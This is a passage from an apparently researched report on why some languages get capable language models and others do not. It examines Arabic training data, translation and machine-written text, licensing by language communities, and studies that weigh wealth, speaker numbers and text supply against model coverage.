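| OpenEuroLLM | Three-year project budget | €37.4 million | at least 24 | up to €1.6 million |
| South Korea's contest | Chips for three teams for six months | $89 million | 1 | $89 million |

The amounts in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 200,000, mainly because they fund different things. OpenSeal's developers paid for a little extra training of an existing model. South Korea is paying three teams to build general models that could compete with the best in the world, and most of that money would be needed whatever language the models were built for.

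Adding a language that a programme has left out costs little compared with the national budgets. At the African project's price, India could record 500 hours of Bhojpuri for about $122,000, roughly 0.01 per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's budget.

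## Data access: what text exists and who can use it

Developers depend on text that speakers of a language have already written, and on permission to use it, because no programme can pay people to produce enough. Five hundred hours of recorded Bhojpuri would contain about 4.5 million words, if people speak at 150 words a minute. The larger Jais 2 model was trained on more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic. Arabov argues that Arabic now has competitive models, and that the main constraints are a lack of good datasets, dialect coverage and reliable testing.

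Developers can lack usable text in a language for four reasons, and Arabic has examples of them all. People may never have written the material down, nobody may have digitised it, the text online may be scarce or poor, or owners may withhold their text from most developers.

Most conversation in Arabic dialects is never written down. *Jais 2* reports about 600 million tokens of dialect text, collected under close human supervision, which is 0.1 per cent of its Arabic text. Transcribing recordings would add only a little more. *Ara-Best-RQ* (2026) describes 13,723 hours of speech, combining most public Arabic datasets with newly crawled material and a little English, French and Italian. A full transcript would have about 125 million words, many of them in Modern Standard Arabic. That is plenty for training a speech recogniser but very little for training a language model.

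Al-Khalifa and colleagues want Arab institutions to digitise manuscripts and cultural archives. In a similar European project, researchers got 2.5 billion tokens from more than 23,000 medieval manuscripts in Latin and Old French, according to Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives the web. At that rate, 100,000 Arabic manuscripts would add about 11 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of Jais 2's training data. A model might learn a lot about history and law from them, but they wouldn't end the shortage of Arabic text.

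Text that is available online can still be scarce or poor in quality. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) compares two text-extraction programs on 10,000 Arabic web pages. The stricter program, which is designed to keep only the main text, extracted 3.8 million words, while the more lenient one extracted 10.6 million. Much of the difference was menus, cookie notices and similar text, but the stricter program also loses some real text, such as short captions.

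Saudi Arabia's data agency, SDAIA, assembled 270 billion tokens of original Arabic for ALLaM from web pages, news, books and transcribed audio. Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) write in *ALLaM* that they have no timeline for sharing the data with researchers and don't know whether they can. Much written dialect is in private chats and closed social media groups, which outside developers should not be able to read.

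### How much of the web is in Arabic

Common Crawl copies billions of web pages in each crawl and lets anyone download them. Most large training sets start from its archive. Common Crawl reports 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 crawl. AlOtaibi and colleagues put Arabic at about 0.6 per cent of pages in the first two crawls of 2025. If that share still holds, the October 2026 crawl would have about 13 million Arabic pages, or one for about every 30 speakers. English, with more than 40 per cent of pages in 2025, would have more than one page for every two speakers.

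Some widely spoken languages have far less web text than Arabic. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report using Common Crawl's statistics for a 2026 crawl, puts Gujarati at 0.0127 per cent of pages and Amharic at 0.0046 per cent. In a crawl of 2.16 billion pages, that would be one page for every 240 native speakers of Gujarati and one for every 350 of Amharic.

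Other organisations measure the web differently. The survey company W3Techs counts websites by language. *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (W3Techs, 2026) gives its figures for English, Spanish and German, and the Arabic figure comes from W3Techs (2026). OBDILCI (2025), an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates each language's share of web content. It also gives each language's share of the world's speakers, counting a person once for each language they speak.

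| Language | Share of speakers | Share of websites, August 2026 | Estimated share of web content, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.1% | 49.5% | 20.1% |
| Spanish | 5.2% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| Arabic | 4.1% | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| German | 1.3% | 5.9% | 2.2% |

German has about 30 times as many websites per speaker as Arabic. But OBDILCI's estimate of Arabic's share of the web is six times that of W3Techs, partly because W3Techs counts websites, so a national newspaper counts the same as a one-page shop. Arabic readers seem to use relatively few, large sites, since W3Techs finds Arabic on 1.0 per cent of the million most popular websites and 4.0 per cent of the top thousand. OBDILCI's estimate is indirect, with a margin of error of 20 per cent. If it is closer to the truth, a lot of Arabic must be on platforms that Common Crawl doesn't reach. Whichever estimate is more accurate, developers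 who rely on Common Crawl get a dataset that is 0.6 per cent Arabic.

The way Common Crawl explores the web may be part of the problem. Its crawler starts from a list of "seed" domains and follows links outwards, so it finds less in regions with few seeds. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. It also explains that the program that labels its pages recognises only 160 languages and treats Arabic as one of them, so it can't tell how much of its Arabic is dialect.

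In 2026 the Qatari institute that builds Fanar donated a list of 30,000 Arabic domains to Common Crawl to help improve its crawl. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) describes how ten native speakers spent about four months rating the domains, each judging 3,000 from samples of 20 articles. Common Crawl removed those that the raters or GPT-4o had rejected, along with low-quality and apparently unreachable ones, which left 19,001. It found only 46 per cent of these in its three latest crawls, and 801 of those it found no longer had any detectable Arabic.

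The Qatari researchers had taken the original list from 80 older Common Crawl archives, so the crawler had visited all these domains before. Some will have since closed or blocked the crawler, and it may have missed others. The 18,200 that Common Crawl kept will become seeds for future crawls, which any developer can use.

### Filters that discard good Arabic

Developers also lose Arabic text when they clean it with rules designed for English. *Jais 3* reviewed samples of the text its filters had removed and found that most of it was valid. One rule rejected paragraphs written in capitals. Arabic has no capitals, so the rule applied only to the Latin letters, and an acronym such as CNN or OPEC was enough to reject an Arabic paragraph. This removed 22 per cent of one news source. A list of obscene words matched part of *zabūn*, which means "customer". Another rule, which required enough common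 function words, rejected 56 per cent of a collection of sayings of the Prophet because the text had vowel marks and the rule's word list didn't.

Removing duplicates caused similar trouble. The standard method links each article to others that resemble it and keeps only one from each chain, which would have deleted 63,485 articles from Arabic Wikipedia. One chain had 12,706 articles about Moroccan villages. When the team compared articles in pairs, it found six true duplicates.

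It is less clear how much cleaning improves a model. AlOtaibi and colleagues trained four copies of a 1.23-billion-parameter model, each on 25 billion tokens of Arabic web text at a different stage of cleaning. On ten Arabic tests, the copy trained on raw text averaged 33.6 per cent, and the one trained on fully cleaned text without duplicates averaged 34.0. The copy trained on fully filtered text that still had duplicates did no better than the one trained on raw text. The researchers conclude that cleaning helps, but differences this small could easily be due to chance, and a model of this size may be too weak to benefit.

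### Counting Arabic tokens

Developers advertise how many Arabic tokens they used, and these numbers have risen fast. They include very different things, though.

MBZUAI announced the first Jais model in 2023 with "a unique and purpose-built dataset of 116 billion Arabic tokens". According to *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), the team started with 55 billion tokens, nearly half of them from C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl. Machine translation of English Wikipedia and English books added 18 billion, for a rounded total of 72 billion. The team trained the model on this text 1.6 times on average, so about 44 billion of the 116 billion tokens, or 38 per cent, were repeats. The amount of text originally written in Arabic may be closer to 52 billion tokens than 55 billion, because the paper's table of untranslated sources includes 3 billion tokens of translated Wikipedia.

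Two years later the Jais 2 team had 624 billion Arabic tokens, almost nine times the earlier 72 billion. The team had reprocessed its earlier collection with looser rules; the Arabic web itself had not grown ninefold. The old filters rejected documents with even a little noise, while the new ones reject only those that are mostly noise and clean the rest. The team also added poetry, literature, scientific text and 26 billion tokens of expert-checked religious material.

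Jais 3 used far less original Arabic than Jais 2. After filtering and removing duplicates, its developers had 28.4 billion tokens from 83 web crawls made between 2013 and 2024, 9.7 billion from literature and news collections, and 11.9 billion from further documents, mainly books supplied by a partner. The total, 50 billion tokens, is 8 per cent of the Jais 2 figure. Stricter rules about duplicates probably explain much of the gap. Arabic news sites often carry the same agency story with small changes, and a developer can count each version or only one. Bari and colleagues removed only exact copies for ALLaM because removing near-copies would have discarded too much scarce text.

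Adding up the sizes of public datasets overstates the supply of text because the datasets overlap. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compares Arabic web collections from different teams and finds that 28.9 billion tokens appear in exactly two of them and another 16.4 billion in three. Two of the best-known collections, C4 and CulturaX, share more than 9 billion tokens.

| Model | Arabic tokens used | Originally written in Arabic | Translated or machine-written | Repeats |
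|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais, 2023 | 116 billion | 52–55 billion | 18 billion | 44 billion |
| ALLaM, 2024 | 540 billion | 270 billion | 270 billion | some, where sources were small |
| Jais 2, 2025 | 624 billion | no breakdown | no breakdown | no breakdown |
| Jais 3, 2026, main stage of added training | about 130 billion | about 50 billion | about 80 billion | almost none |

Humain's later model, ALLaM 34B, belongs near the second row. Arab News calls the model's 500 billion tokens the largest Arabic dataset ever used, but SDAIA had already reported 540 billion for the earlier ALLaM models. Half of those 540 billion were translated, so the 500 billion may well include a large translated share too.

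The counts also depend on the tokenizer. Sahu and colleagues found that GPT-2's tokenizer used 4.17 tokens per Arabic word, compared with 1.05 for their own. The same text that came to 72 billion tokens for the first Jais would have come to about 286 billion with GPT-2's tokenizer. Jais 3's tokenizer uses 1.86 tokens per word, so the fall from Jais 2 to Jais 3 may be larger in words than in tokens.

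### Enough text for 70 billion parameters

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a rule of thumb for how much text a model needs. They trained more than 400 models to find how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more text. They found that model size and the amount of text should grow in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The rule is often called Chinchilla, after the model they built to test it.

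By this rule, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.4 trillion tokens. Jais 2's 624 billion Arabic tokens are 45 per cent of that. Used alone and only once, they would be enough for a model with 31 billion parameters. The 50 billion tokens of original Arabic in Jais 3 would be enough for one with 2.5 billion.

To make up the difference, a developer can repeat the Arabic text, translate more text into Arabic or add other languages. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text. It would take 2.2 passes through Jais 2's Arabic text to reach 1.4 trillion tokens. With the stricter count of 50 billion tokens, reaching the same total would take 28 passes, and the later ones would teach the model very little.

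The Jais 2 team instead added its 1.6 trillion tokens of other web text, mathematics and code, which took the total well past the target. A shortage of Arabic can't have been the only reason, since the team could have repeated the Arabic text it had. Extra Arabic also seemed to help little. In one experiment, the team varied the last tenth of a 2.7-billion-parameter model's training. The model averaged 43.0 per cent on Arabic tests when that stage was 80 per cent Arabic, and 42.7 per cent when it was 20 per cent Arabic with much more mathematics. But most of those tests were Arabic versions of English ones, so they would measure little of what a model had learned about Arab life from Arabic sources.

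Most current models go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. The rule minimises the cost of training, but developers who expect many users also want a model that is cheaper to run, so they train a smaller one on more text. K2 Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model, the starting point for one of the Jais 3 models, was trained on 21.9 trillion tokens, or about 3,100 per parameter. At that ratio, all the Arabic in Jais 2 would be enough for a model with about 200 million parameters, only a little larger than AraBERT. Even by generous counts, there is too little Arabic text to build a modern chatbot from it alone.

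### Translated and machine-written Arabic

Machine translation is the quickest way to produce more Arabic text. SDAIA doubled its Arabic collection for ALLaM by translating English Wikipedia, books, web pages and scientific papers. Science makes up 22 per cent of the translated text, while the original Arabic text has no separate science category. Abbas and colleagues similarly used translation to fill gaps in formal and technical Arabic for Qatar's Fanar 2.0.

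Researchers disagree about what SDAIA's experiments showed. Al-Khalifa and colleagues, citing a 2025 version of the ALLaM paper, write that models trained without translated text had a higher training loss, meaning that they predicted their training text less well. But the 2024 version reports that training without translated text gave a lower loss.

The direction of the difference in training loss is weak evidence either way. Training loss measures how well a model predicts the text it is learning from, and the two models were learning from different text. Adding text that is easy to predict lowers the loss even if the model learns nothing useful from it. Bari and colleagues' other results are more informative. With translated text, training had fewer sudden jumps in the size of the adjustments to the model, which can ruin a training run, and the model lost less of its English ability. They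 think that seeing the same kind of content in both languages helps a model connect them. Their results fit that explanation but don't separate it from the effect of more varied text.

The main objection to translation, which Al-Khalifa and colleagues share, is that a translated text keeps the assumptions of the original. An American guide to renting a flat still describes American leases when it is translated into Arabic. A model trained on thousands of such guides may give a tenant in Amman a fluent but wrong answer. The risk is smaller for chemistry than for family law, so it matters what developers translate. Most of the translated text for the first Jais came from fiction and non-fiction books.

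Translation can also damage the content. When the Jais 3 team translated long mathematical derivations, the output often broke off early, so the team cut mathematics from 31 to about 14 per cent of the text it planned to translate. Human raters gave the translations an average of 4.95 out of 5, but they saw only 50 short samples, which would not have revealed the truncation.

Jais 3 relies most heavily on machine-written text for Arabic dialects. The team used GLM-5, a Chinese model, to translate English conversations into the dialects, and Jais 2 to write a second version of each. Another language model then scored both versions for accuracy of dialect, meaning and naturalness. The Arabic text in these conversations totals about 15 billion tokens, roughly 25 times the amount of curated dialect text in Jais 2's training data. The team also converted 30 billion tokens of English web text into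 Arabizi, the informal spelling of Arabic in Latin letters.

As a result, language models generated most of the dialect text in Jais 3's added training. Those models and the ones that judged their output had learned from little real dialect, so they may repeat each other's mistakes. Conversations translated from English into Moroccan Arabic are also unlikely to cover what Moroccans discuss. The generated text probably still teaches a model common words and grammar, which is useful when there is almost no other dialect text.

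### Institutions that open or close their archives

A government can give its own developers text that nobody else has. SDAIA is unusually well placed to do this because it sets the rules for Saudi government data and also built ALLaM. Ministries hold laws, rulings, forms and letters that would be valuable for training a model to handle public services. Bari and colleagues list books on law, but no ministry records, among the sources for the first ALLaM models. If Humain gets access to such records for later models, foreign competitors will find it hard to match the advantage, and outsiders will have difficulty checking what the models learned.

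Other public bodies publish their text for everyone. Arabic is one of the United Nations' six official languages, and UN documents supplied almost 500 million tokens of careful formal Arabic for the first Jais model. The UN publishes nothing comparable in Gujarati or Amharic. In Denmark, companies, universities and government institutions contributed to an openly licensed collection that has more than four times as many tokens as comparable Danish collections, according to Common Crawl.

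Broadcasters matter most for speech data. Al Jazeera, which the Qatari state funds, let the Qatar Computing Research Institute turn its programmes into research datasets. One of these, QASR, was released in 2021 and has about 2,000 hours of transcribed speech in Modern Standard Arabic and several dialects. The arrangement was presumably easier because both institutions depend on the same state. News and interviews are more formal than talk at home, so even a complete television archive would underrepresent a dialect's everyday speech.

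Books are harder to get legally. The first Jais drew on about 6,500 Arabic books from a public collection. Its English books came partly from Books3, which Sahu and colleagues say was derived from a private file-sharing site. They translated 15 billion tokens of Books3 into Arabic, so about a fifth of the distinct Arabic text in the first Jais was machine-translated from pirated books. A Danish anti-piracy group got Books3 taken offline in August 2023, the month Jais appeared. For Jais 3, an unnamed partner supplied Arabic books. The developers have published only samples of their training data, so other teams can use the model but would have to find their own books.

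Websites can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl complies. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the sites behind C4, the collection that supplied much of the Arabic text for the first Jais model. In about a year, sites holding 5 per cent of C4's tokens had barred AI crawlers completely. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was 28 per cent. These results are mainly about English, and Arabic sites may behave differently. But Arabic has fewer good sources, so the supply could shrink noticeably if a handful of large newspapers barred crawlers.

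Such restrictions favour developers who started early. They still have the archives they downloaded, and only a few delete text from sites that have since objected. The Swiss team behind Apertus did so and accepted a smaller collection. A new Arabic project that also honoured these objections would start with less text than Jais had in 2023.

Developers can pay for text, but it is expensive. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a deal under which a technology company would pay $5,000 per book for three years' use in training, half of it for the author. At that price, 10,000 Arabic books of 100,000 words each would cost $50 million and provide a billion words. The estimated chip rental for the larger Jais 2 was about $2 million. Arab publishers would probably accept much less than HarperCollins, but even at a tenth of the price the books would cost more than the chip rental.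 This helps explain why developers translate text instead.

### Control by language communities

Some speakers of small languages don't want their data open to everyone. The best-known example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it asked people to read sentences aloud in Māori and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build a speech recogniser, which it needed to transcribe decades of interviews with elders. It has refused to release the recordings for general use.

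Te Hiku's licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. The broadcaster looks after the data on behalf of the people who gave it, and decides case by case who may use it and whether the use benefits Māori. Its leaders point out that New Zealand's schools once punished children for speaking the language. They argue that it would be wrong for foreign companies to take what survived, build products from it and sell them back to Māori. Another, more practical argument is that people may record more material, and more personal material, if they trust whoever keeps it.

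The Nwulite Obodo licence, whose name is Igbo, is meant to protect African data without closing it completely. Legal researchers at the University of Pretoria led its development. Users in Africa and other developing regions can use a dataset on easy terms, while users in rich countries have to share some benefit, in money or another form, with the community that created it. An ordinary open licence gives a student in Lagos and a trillion-dollar company the same rights, though only the company has the chips to profit from the data on a large scale.

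This control makes open research harder. Developers who train a model on a hundred datasets have to meet the conditions of all of them, so they tend to leave out any dataset that needs separate negotiation. Researchers can't easily check or repeat results from data they can't see. Rules based on a user's location are also hard to apply to a project with members in Nairobi and Toronto, or to open models that anyone can download and sell. And if a community withholds its data, global models may handle its language badly, which hurts speakers who would have preferred a better tool to control over the data.

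A licence also binds only those who ask for the data, so Te Hiku's refusal to share its recordings protected them but couldn't keep the Māori language out of a commercial model. OpenAI's 2022 speech model, Whisper, was trained on more than 1,300 hours of audio labelled as Māori, several times what Te Hiku had collected in its campaign. Te Hiku's staff objected that nobody had consulted Māori about it.

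Te Hiku's approach would be difficult to apply to Arabic. Te Hiku answers to a few tribes that have recognised institutions and know one another, but no organisation could plausibly grant or refuse permission on behalf of Arabic speakers in every country. A government that claimed the role might use it to keep out critics and competitors. A single dialect is a more realistic unit, but Moroccan or Sudanese Arabic still has tens of millions of speakers and no organisation to act for them, so whoever pays for the recordings will probably set the terms.

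## Whether money, data or number of speakers decides which languages get models

The usual explanation of why some languages get capable models before others is economic:

1. A capable model needs a great deal of text and computing power.
2. Text and computing power cost money.
3. Money goes to languages whose speakers are wealthy or whose governments back them.
4. Those languages therefore get capable models first.

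A rival explanation is that developers choose the languages with the most speakers. The effect of speaker numbers is hard to separate from the effects of money and data, because a language with more speakers usually also has a larger economy and more text.

### How much text a language needs

Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, tested nine models in 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. The models played 14 text games, such as describing a word without using certain forbidden ones, and a program scored how well they followed the rules and solved the task. The researchers then compared the scores with the amount of text each language has in two large public web collections, using Spearman's correlation. This is 1 if two rankings have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

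The correlation was 0.72 for the seven open-weight models but close to zero for the two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The collections have about 35 trillion words of English and less than 2 billion of Maltese, yet GPT-5.4 scored 92 out of 100 in both languages. Some of its lower scores probably come from faults in the test. In one game it scored 100 in 25 languages but 3 in Irish, where Claude scored 97. Hakimov and colleagues attribute a few such results to the rules used to parse the models' answers.

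They conclude that equal quality across languages is achievable, but not from public web text alone. The claim about web text is less certain because OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data. The companies may have bought or generated Maltese text, or their models may have learned enough from other languages to need little of it. Model size may matter too, although an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters did worse than two far smaller ones.

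The first premise therefore holds for the model as a whole, but a model can be good at Maltese without trillions of words of Maltese. The amount of text still matters a lot for the open-weight models, which a small country can adapt and run itself. All seven of these models did worse in either Irish or Maltese than in any other EU language.

Text also predicts quality better than number of speakers does. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, scored 8,168 languages on six kinds of resource: text collections, models, benchmarks, translated sentence pairs, grammars and dictionaries. In the 112 languages where they could test reading comprehension, results had a correlation of 0.69 with translated sentence pairs and 0.27 with number of speakers. Machine translation results, across 807 languages, correlated only slightly more with text collections (0.49) than with number of speakers (0.41).

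Massoud and Ahmadi write that their combined score is consistently a better predictor than number of speakers. But in their table, number of speakers is the better predictor for translation, where the combined score reaches only 0.37. They also acknowledge that they tested on translated texts, many from the Bible, and that this favours languages that already have such texts.

### Who pays for the text

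The second premise is plainly true of general models, which cost millions of dollars to train. It is much weaker for adding another language. OpenSeal showed that this can cost very little once other people have written, translated and collected the text.

Wealth matters before anyone starts building a model. People produce text over decades with the help of schools, publishers and internet access, and a developer who downloads that text pays almost none of the cost of producing it. A poor community may therefore lack text even if a donor offers to pay for the chips.

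But text can exist for reasons unrelated to the wealth of current speakers. Occhini and colleagues find many models for Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English, which have no native speakers and no economy. Scholars have spent centuries editing texts in these languages, and the texts are out of copyright. Hobbyists matter too. In 2013, Microsoft offered translation for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*. According to Occhini and colleagues, Igbo and Somali had no translation system at the time.

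Missionaries probably had a larger effect than number of speakers on which languages get models. Among the features Occhini and colleagues used to predict how many models a language has, the existence of a Bible translation had the largest coefficient, about twice that of number of speakers. A Bible gives developers a long, carefully spelled text that they can match verse by verse with translations in hundreds of other languages. Churches paid for many of these translations in places where no company saw a market.

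### Wealth against number of speakers

The best-known test of the third premise predates today's models. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) searched more than 60,000 research papers for language names to see whether the number of papers on a language depends more on how many people use it or on the size of their economy. They estimated the size of that economy by giving each language a share of national GDP equal to its speakers' share of the population. Nahuatl's 1.7 million speakers are about 1.3 per cent of Mexico's population, so Nahuatl got 1.3 per cent of Mexico's GDP.

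Most languages have no papers, so Blasi and colleagues built their statistical model in two parts. One estimated the chance that a language is never studied, and the other estimated the number of papers on the rest. Each part could use GDP, number of users or neither, which gave nine versions. They scored each version by how well it predicted the number of papers on languages left out of the calculation.

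The version with GDP in both parts did best. The version with number of users in both parts scored 69.8 points lower, with a standard error of 13.2, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The version with neither scored 437.1 points lower than the GDP version, so number of users alone achieved 84 per cent of the improvement that GDP did.

The study calculates a language's GDP by multiplying its number of speakers by the average income in their country. The result therefore means that income matters in addition to the number of speakers, and doesn't show that the number of speakers is unimportant. Blasi and colleagues call the finding preliminary and warn that GDP and number of speakers overlap heavily. Their method also assumes that Nahuatl speakers earn as much as other Mexicans, although they are much poorer on average.

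Blasi and colleagues counted 25 studies of translation from German into English in the research they collected, and 33 from English into German. For Bengali, which has more than 230 million speakers, they found two studies of translation into English and none from English. Researchers had little professional reason to correct this imbalance, since papers that covered more languages did not get more citations.

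Papers are a poor measure of model development, because companies leave much of their technology unpublished. But more recent evidence from the models themselves supports the same conclusion. *TiEBe* (2025) reports how well models answered questions about notable events in different countries. When the questions were in a country's own language, accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 with GDP and very little with population. The correlation with GDP was weaker when the questions were in English, so the models' command of the local language probably contributed to it. The other likely reason is that rich countries get more news coverage.

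### Breton, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin

Occhini and colleagues compared the number of speakers with the number of models on Hugging Face for the 1,732 languages that have at least one model there. With both numbers on logarithmic scales, the slope was 0.312, so a language with ten times as many speakers tends to have about twice as many models (10^0.312 ≈ 2.05). The number of speakers accounts for 30 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.304). Without the 20 most widely spoken languages, the slope fell only to 0.285.

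The calculation omits languages without any model. Most of those are small, so including them would probably make number of speakers look more important.

The remaining 70 per cent includes cases such as Breton, which has about 200,000 speakers in France but as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers, mainly in Nigeria. The fitted line predicts nearly five times as many models for Igbo as for Breton. Income explains much of this gap. Income per person is roughly $46,000 in France and $1,000 in Nigeria, which gives Breton speakers a combined GDP of about $9 billion and Igbo speakers one of about $31 billion. Igbo has 155 times as many speakers but only about three times the GDP, though GDP would still predict more models for Igbo.

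Nigerian Pidgin's small number of models is harder to explain by money. The language has about 85 million speakers and, by the same estimate, an economy nine times as large as Breton's, but only ten models. It has no official status, and Nigerians who speak it generally learn to read and write in English. Wu Chinese, the language of Shanghai, has about 80 million speakers and also has ten models. Its speakers live in one of the richest parts of China, but they write in Mandarin.

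Nigerian Pidgin is not an extreme outlier, however. If the differences from the line followed a normal distribution, about 100 of the 1,732 languages would fall at least as far below it. The geographical pattern is stronger evidence than any single case. The languages with far fewer models than expected are mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East, while those with far more are overwhelmingly European.

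A few outliers result from how data is labelled. Massoud and Ahmadi give Malay a score of only 24 out of 100 despite about 250 million speakers. That count covers the whole Malay group of languages, while developers label most of the data as Indonesian, which ranks 11th in the world.

### Official backing

A country's wealth does not guarantee models for its small languages. Most languages of the United States and Australia, including most Indigenous ones, have no model. (Occhini and colleagues write at one point that both countries leave behind every language except English, but this is inconsistent with their own figures.) In northern Europe, by contrast, Inari Saami and South Saami have only a few hundred speakers each but far more models than expected for their size.

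Finland and Australia are both wealthy, so national income can't explain this difference. Occhini and colleagues credit the European Union's support for minority languages. That can be only part of the answer, because many South Saami speakers live in Norway, outside the Union. Norway has its own Saami policy and has paid researchers for about 20 years to develop spelling checkers and other Saami language tools.

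Across all languages, official backing seems to matter about as much as number of speakers. Massoud and Ahmadi used a scale of language vitality that runs from 0 for international languages to 10 for extinct ones. Their resource score had a correlation of −0.445 with this scale and 0.456 with number of speakers, neither of which is strong. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, likewise found wide gaps between languages of similar size and vitality.

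Official status is neither necessary nor sufficient for a language to get a good model. Breton has no official status in France, but it has educated speakers with internet access and time to volunteer. Irish is an official language of both Ireland and the European Union, but that status doesn't supply the text a good model needs. The best open-weight model in the tests by Hakimov and colleagues scored 40.5 in Irish, against 65.6 in English.

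### An index of readiness

Occhini and colleagues built an index called EQUATE to find languages that could support models but have few or none. It combines 29 features in three groups:

- **AI resources**, such as web text, translated text and linguistic archives.
- **Digital infrastructure**, such as phones, home internet and connection speeds.
- **Social and economic conditions**, such as income, schooling, literacy and official status.

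The researchers scale most features from 0.01 to 1, with weights based on rankings by 48 experts. They take a weighted geometric mean within each group, then multiply the three results and take the cube root. Finally, they reduce the score for each yes-or-no condition a language fails, such as whether its country has a cybersecurity law.

Multiplying the scores makes a serious weakness count more than in an ordinary average. A language with 0.1 for AI resources, 0.5 for infrastructure and 0.8 for social conditions has an ordinary average of 0.47, but a geometric mean of 0.34. If it also failed a condition with a weight of 0.2, its score would fall by a fifth, to 0.27.

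The features predict how many models a language has now, but the role of wealth depends on the method. In one analysis, Occhini and colleagues used a program to select the most useful individual features. A Bible translation, number of speakers, translated text and speech recordings had significant effects, but no measure of income or infrastructure did. In the other analysis, they merged the features into two scores, one mainly for AI resources and one for infrastructure and social conditions. Both scores predicted the number of models, with nearly equal coefficients of 0.229 and 0.215.

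The second analysis is probably the better guide to the effect of wealth. Income, schooling and internet access rise together, so a regression can't easily separate their effects. But the AI resources score includes the number of datasets on Hugging Face, and people who upload models often upload datasets too, so part of the relationship between the score and the number of models is built in.

The index lists 597 languages, mainly in Africa and Asia, that have fewer than three models or other language tools but look ready for more. But its economic figures describe whole regions or countries, so it assigns an Aboriginal community in Queensland the same income and schooling figures as its white neighbours. Occhini and colleagues stress that readiness doesn't mean a community wants a model.

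### Dialects

Wealth seems to matter much less for differences between dialects of the same language. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen, 2023) measures how much worse translation and speech recognition systems perform on dialects than on a standard or best-handled variety of the same language. It covers 30 varieties of seven languages for translation, 16 of them Arabic, and 33 varieties for speech recognition. It then tests whether the gaps correlate with GDP, income per person, population, human development and similarity of vocabulary.

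GDP helped predict performance for some systems but not others, and its correlations were weak on average. Similarity of vocabulary mattered in every test. Its correlation with translation quality was 0.69 from a dialect into English and 0.48 into the dialect. In speech recognition, multilingual systems lost more accuracy in dialects from countries with higher incomes. Kantharuban and colleagues write that income per person made no difference in translation, although they mark a correlation of 0.31 for translation into English as significant in their table.

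The likely reason is that developers had used hardly any dialect text, so the systems did well in dialects that happened to resemble the training data. This limits the economic argument more than it refutes it, because speakers' wealth cannot have affected the result if nobody has spent money on their dialect. Dialect speakers in the Gulf are richer than those in Sudan, but that helps them only if developers collect text or speech in their dialect.

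Collecting more text helped, though unevenly. Extra training on everyday spoken Malay improved one translation system quickly and barely changed another.

The table gives the correlations with quality that these studies found. Kantharuban and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which compares the values themselves, while the other studies compared rankings.

| Study | What it measured | Speakers or population | GDP | Text or similarity |
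|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massoud and Ahmadi | Reading comprehension, 112 languages | 0.27 | not tested | 0.69 |
| Massoud and Ahmadi | Translation, 807 languages | 0.41 | not tested | 0.49 |
| *TiEBe* | Knowledge of events, in local languages | weak | 0.77 | not tested |
| Hakimov and colleagues | Games, seven open-weight models | not tested | 0.22 to 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Hakimov and colleagues | Games, two commercial models | not tested | −0.13 and −0.02 | 0.03 and 0.06 |
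| Kantharuban and colleagues | Translation from dialects into English | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.69 |

### Correlation and cause

None of these studies shows that money causes a language to get models. Reverse causation is implausible for GDP, because language models are too new to have made some language communities rich and others poor. But the link between text and models is partly circular. People publish machine-translated pages, and crawlers count them as text in the language. Speakers whose language works badly in a chatbot may also write to it in English, which leaves less text in their own language for the next model.

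Official status could also produce both wealth and models. When a state adopts a language for schools, courts and offices, its speakers can get better jobs without changing language, publishers gain a market, and civil servants produce documents that developers can use. The government is also likely to include the language in its national model. Income and the number of models would then rise together even if companies ignored income. Wealth can also lead to official status, since a rich region such as Catalonia has more power to demand recognition for its language.

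Cross-lingual transfer weakens the link between how much is spent on a language and how well models handle it, because money spent on one language can also improve models' performance in a related one. In tests by Hakimov and colleagues, the models' average score was slightly higher in Serbian than in Spanish, although Serbian has a seventieth as much web text. Serbian and Croatian are so alike that a model trained on text in one learns most of the other, and the tests used the Latin script for both. Each language was tested only once, so Serbian's lead over Spanish may be chance, but a language with so little text would be expected to score far lower than Spanish.

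Transfer may also explain a result that wealth and number of speakers do not. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) reports that three commercial and open models, including GPT-4o, had the lowest comprehension scores in Greek and Japanese and some of the highest in Italian and Spanish. Japanese has more speakers, a larger economy and more web text than Italian, but Italian shares a script and much vocabulary with several other well-supported languages. The ranking depends on the test, however, since Hakimov and colleagues found Greek slightly ahead of Spanish.

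### A better test

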